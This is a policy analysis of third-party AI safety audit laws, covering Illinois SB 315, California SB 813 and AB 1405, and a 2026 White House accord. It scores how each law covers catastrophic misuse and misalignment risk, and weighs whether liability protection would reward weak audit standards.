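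The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks, which also covers transparency reports and misleading statements. The auditor must have worked with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

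The auditor's report describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The developer is penalised for failing to have an audit, not for receiving a bad report. However, a report that the developer broke its own framework would give the attorney general a reason to sue.

A developer's framework might require outsiders to attack its biological-weapons filter before each release, and require the company to delay the release if more than five attacks succeed. An auditor would then have to find out whether the attacks took place and what the company did about the results. If the framework only requires staff to review the filter, the auditor could confirm the review and find substantial compliance, even if the filter barely works. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model,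 although an auditor could argue that access to one is "reasonably necessary".

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need. The first auditors will still have little experience to draw on, because the Act's framework requirement takes effect the same day as its audit requirement.

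### California's verifiers and registered auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. One of them, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organization" (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how auditors can apply for this status, what qualifies them, and how they can lose it. Applicants must explain the metrics and methods they would use to assess an AI system's risks. The agency must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

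Under California's law on third-party AI assessments, no company has to use a verifier. The law does not create a certificate or mention catastrophic risk, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include a hiring tool. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for such assessments. An earlier version went further, with audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. That phrase is not in the final text.

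The companion law, AB 1405, regulates audits of the controls that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public registry before selling or conducting such an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous twelve months. Their reports must list anything within the scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these rules by following their own professional standards, so firms that already write SOC 2 reports can easily start doing these audits.

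SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the registry wouldn't affect a developer that chose not to have one. AB 1405 wouldn't automatically cover an AIUC-1 audit, which checks an agent against a private standard. The independence rules would apply to AIUC's combination of roles only if its auditors also claimed to check compliance with California law.

An audit against a standard identified under SB 813 gives a developer little legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could show the jury that outsiders had examined its safeguards, but the plaintiff could cite the audit's list of gaps to argue that the auditor never tested the safeguard that failed.

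### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the Associated Press described as an accord to "self-police" AI development. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and that Trump called it "morally binding".

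An external auditor could still be useful, particularly for companies whose existing audits exclude research systems. How useful depends on the standard the auditor applies and who can read the report. A bad report would have no legal consequence under the accord.

Illinois must designate federal laws or guidance that developers can follow instead of its own Act, provided those laws or guidance include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. The accord alone seems unlikely to qualify, but it could matter more if a federal agency turned it into detailed guidance.

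### Scores for the laws and the Code

Each group of answers again follows the order of the four tests on the coverage scale.

| Law or document | Catastrophic misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Yes, yes, partly, yes | Yes, yes, partly, yes |
| California SB 53 | Yes, partly, no, partly | Yes, partly, no, partly |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, partly, no, partly | Yes, partly, no, partly |
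| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, partly, partly, partly | Yes, partly, partly, partly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, no, no, no | No, no, no, no |

The Code scores highest because it requires safeguards for both risks and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to reduce them. Those scores depend on the Commission using its powers, which are only a few months old. Illinois gets "partly" for testing because an auditor has to check whether any outside tests in the framework took place. The accord has no score, since its signatories have no enforceable duties.

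### Will law pull certification towards severe risks?

Some people expect these laws to create an auditing industry. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" and that more requirements will follow California's two laws. Such an industry is plausible because large developers will have to pay for audits of their safety frameworks from 2028, and auditors will want agreed criteria, if only to defend their conclusions. The Cloud Security Alliance plans to finish its Catastrophic Risk Annex in December 2027, a month before the Illinois audits start. Auditors could use the annex's tests of kill switches and containment if the developer's framework included similar safeguards.

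But the demand will come from very few companies. A vendor that builds agents on somebody else's model will usually fall below the computing threshold, and its customers will keep asking for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem when it wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

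Laws are therefore more likely to create a separate audit for frontier developers than to change the certificates most buyers see. Buyers could ask a vendor for both its certificate and the Illinois audit report on the company that developed its model. Europe's high-risk rules, by contrast, encourage standards writers to concentrate on uses such as hiring.

### Would legal protection reward weak standards?

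Lawmakers can encourage audits by offering certified companies protection from lawsuits. Critics worry that companies would buy the cheapest certificate that qualifies. For example, if a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, full protection is worth about $1 million a year. If one certifier charges $100,000 to read the developer's policies, another charges $800,000 to test its models, and both certificates bring the same protection, the developer saves $700,000 by choosing the weaker one. It then skips the tests that could have found the fault that leads to a lawsuit.

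None of the US laws described here offers that bargain, but legislators have considered similar ones. *California Senate Bill SB813*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, summarizes an earlier SB 813 and mentions a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models. An Illinois bill would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. A developer can easily publish a protocol without showing that its safeguards work.

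Supporters of protection reasonably reply that an honest audit creates a record of faults that a plaintiff can use, so a careful company may prefer not to commission one unless it gets some legal benefit. Protection could also raise standards if the government approved only demanding ones. The EU's presumption of conformity works somewhat like this, since the Commission decides which standards qualify and the presumption covers only what each standard addresses. The presumption doesn't settle whether a victim can sue for damages.

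The critics are right to oppose blanket protection from liability, at least while no certificate tests for misalignment and the few outside tests for catastrophic misuse are optional. SB 813's approach is better because a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. Judges and juries will need help telling the two apart, and AB 1405 should provide some by requiring auditors to disclose what they didn't examine.
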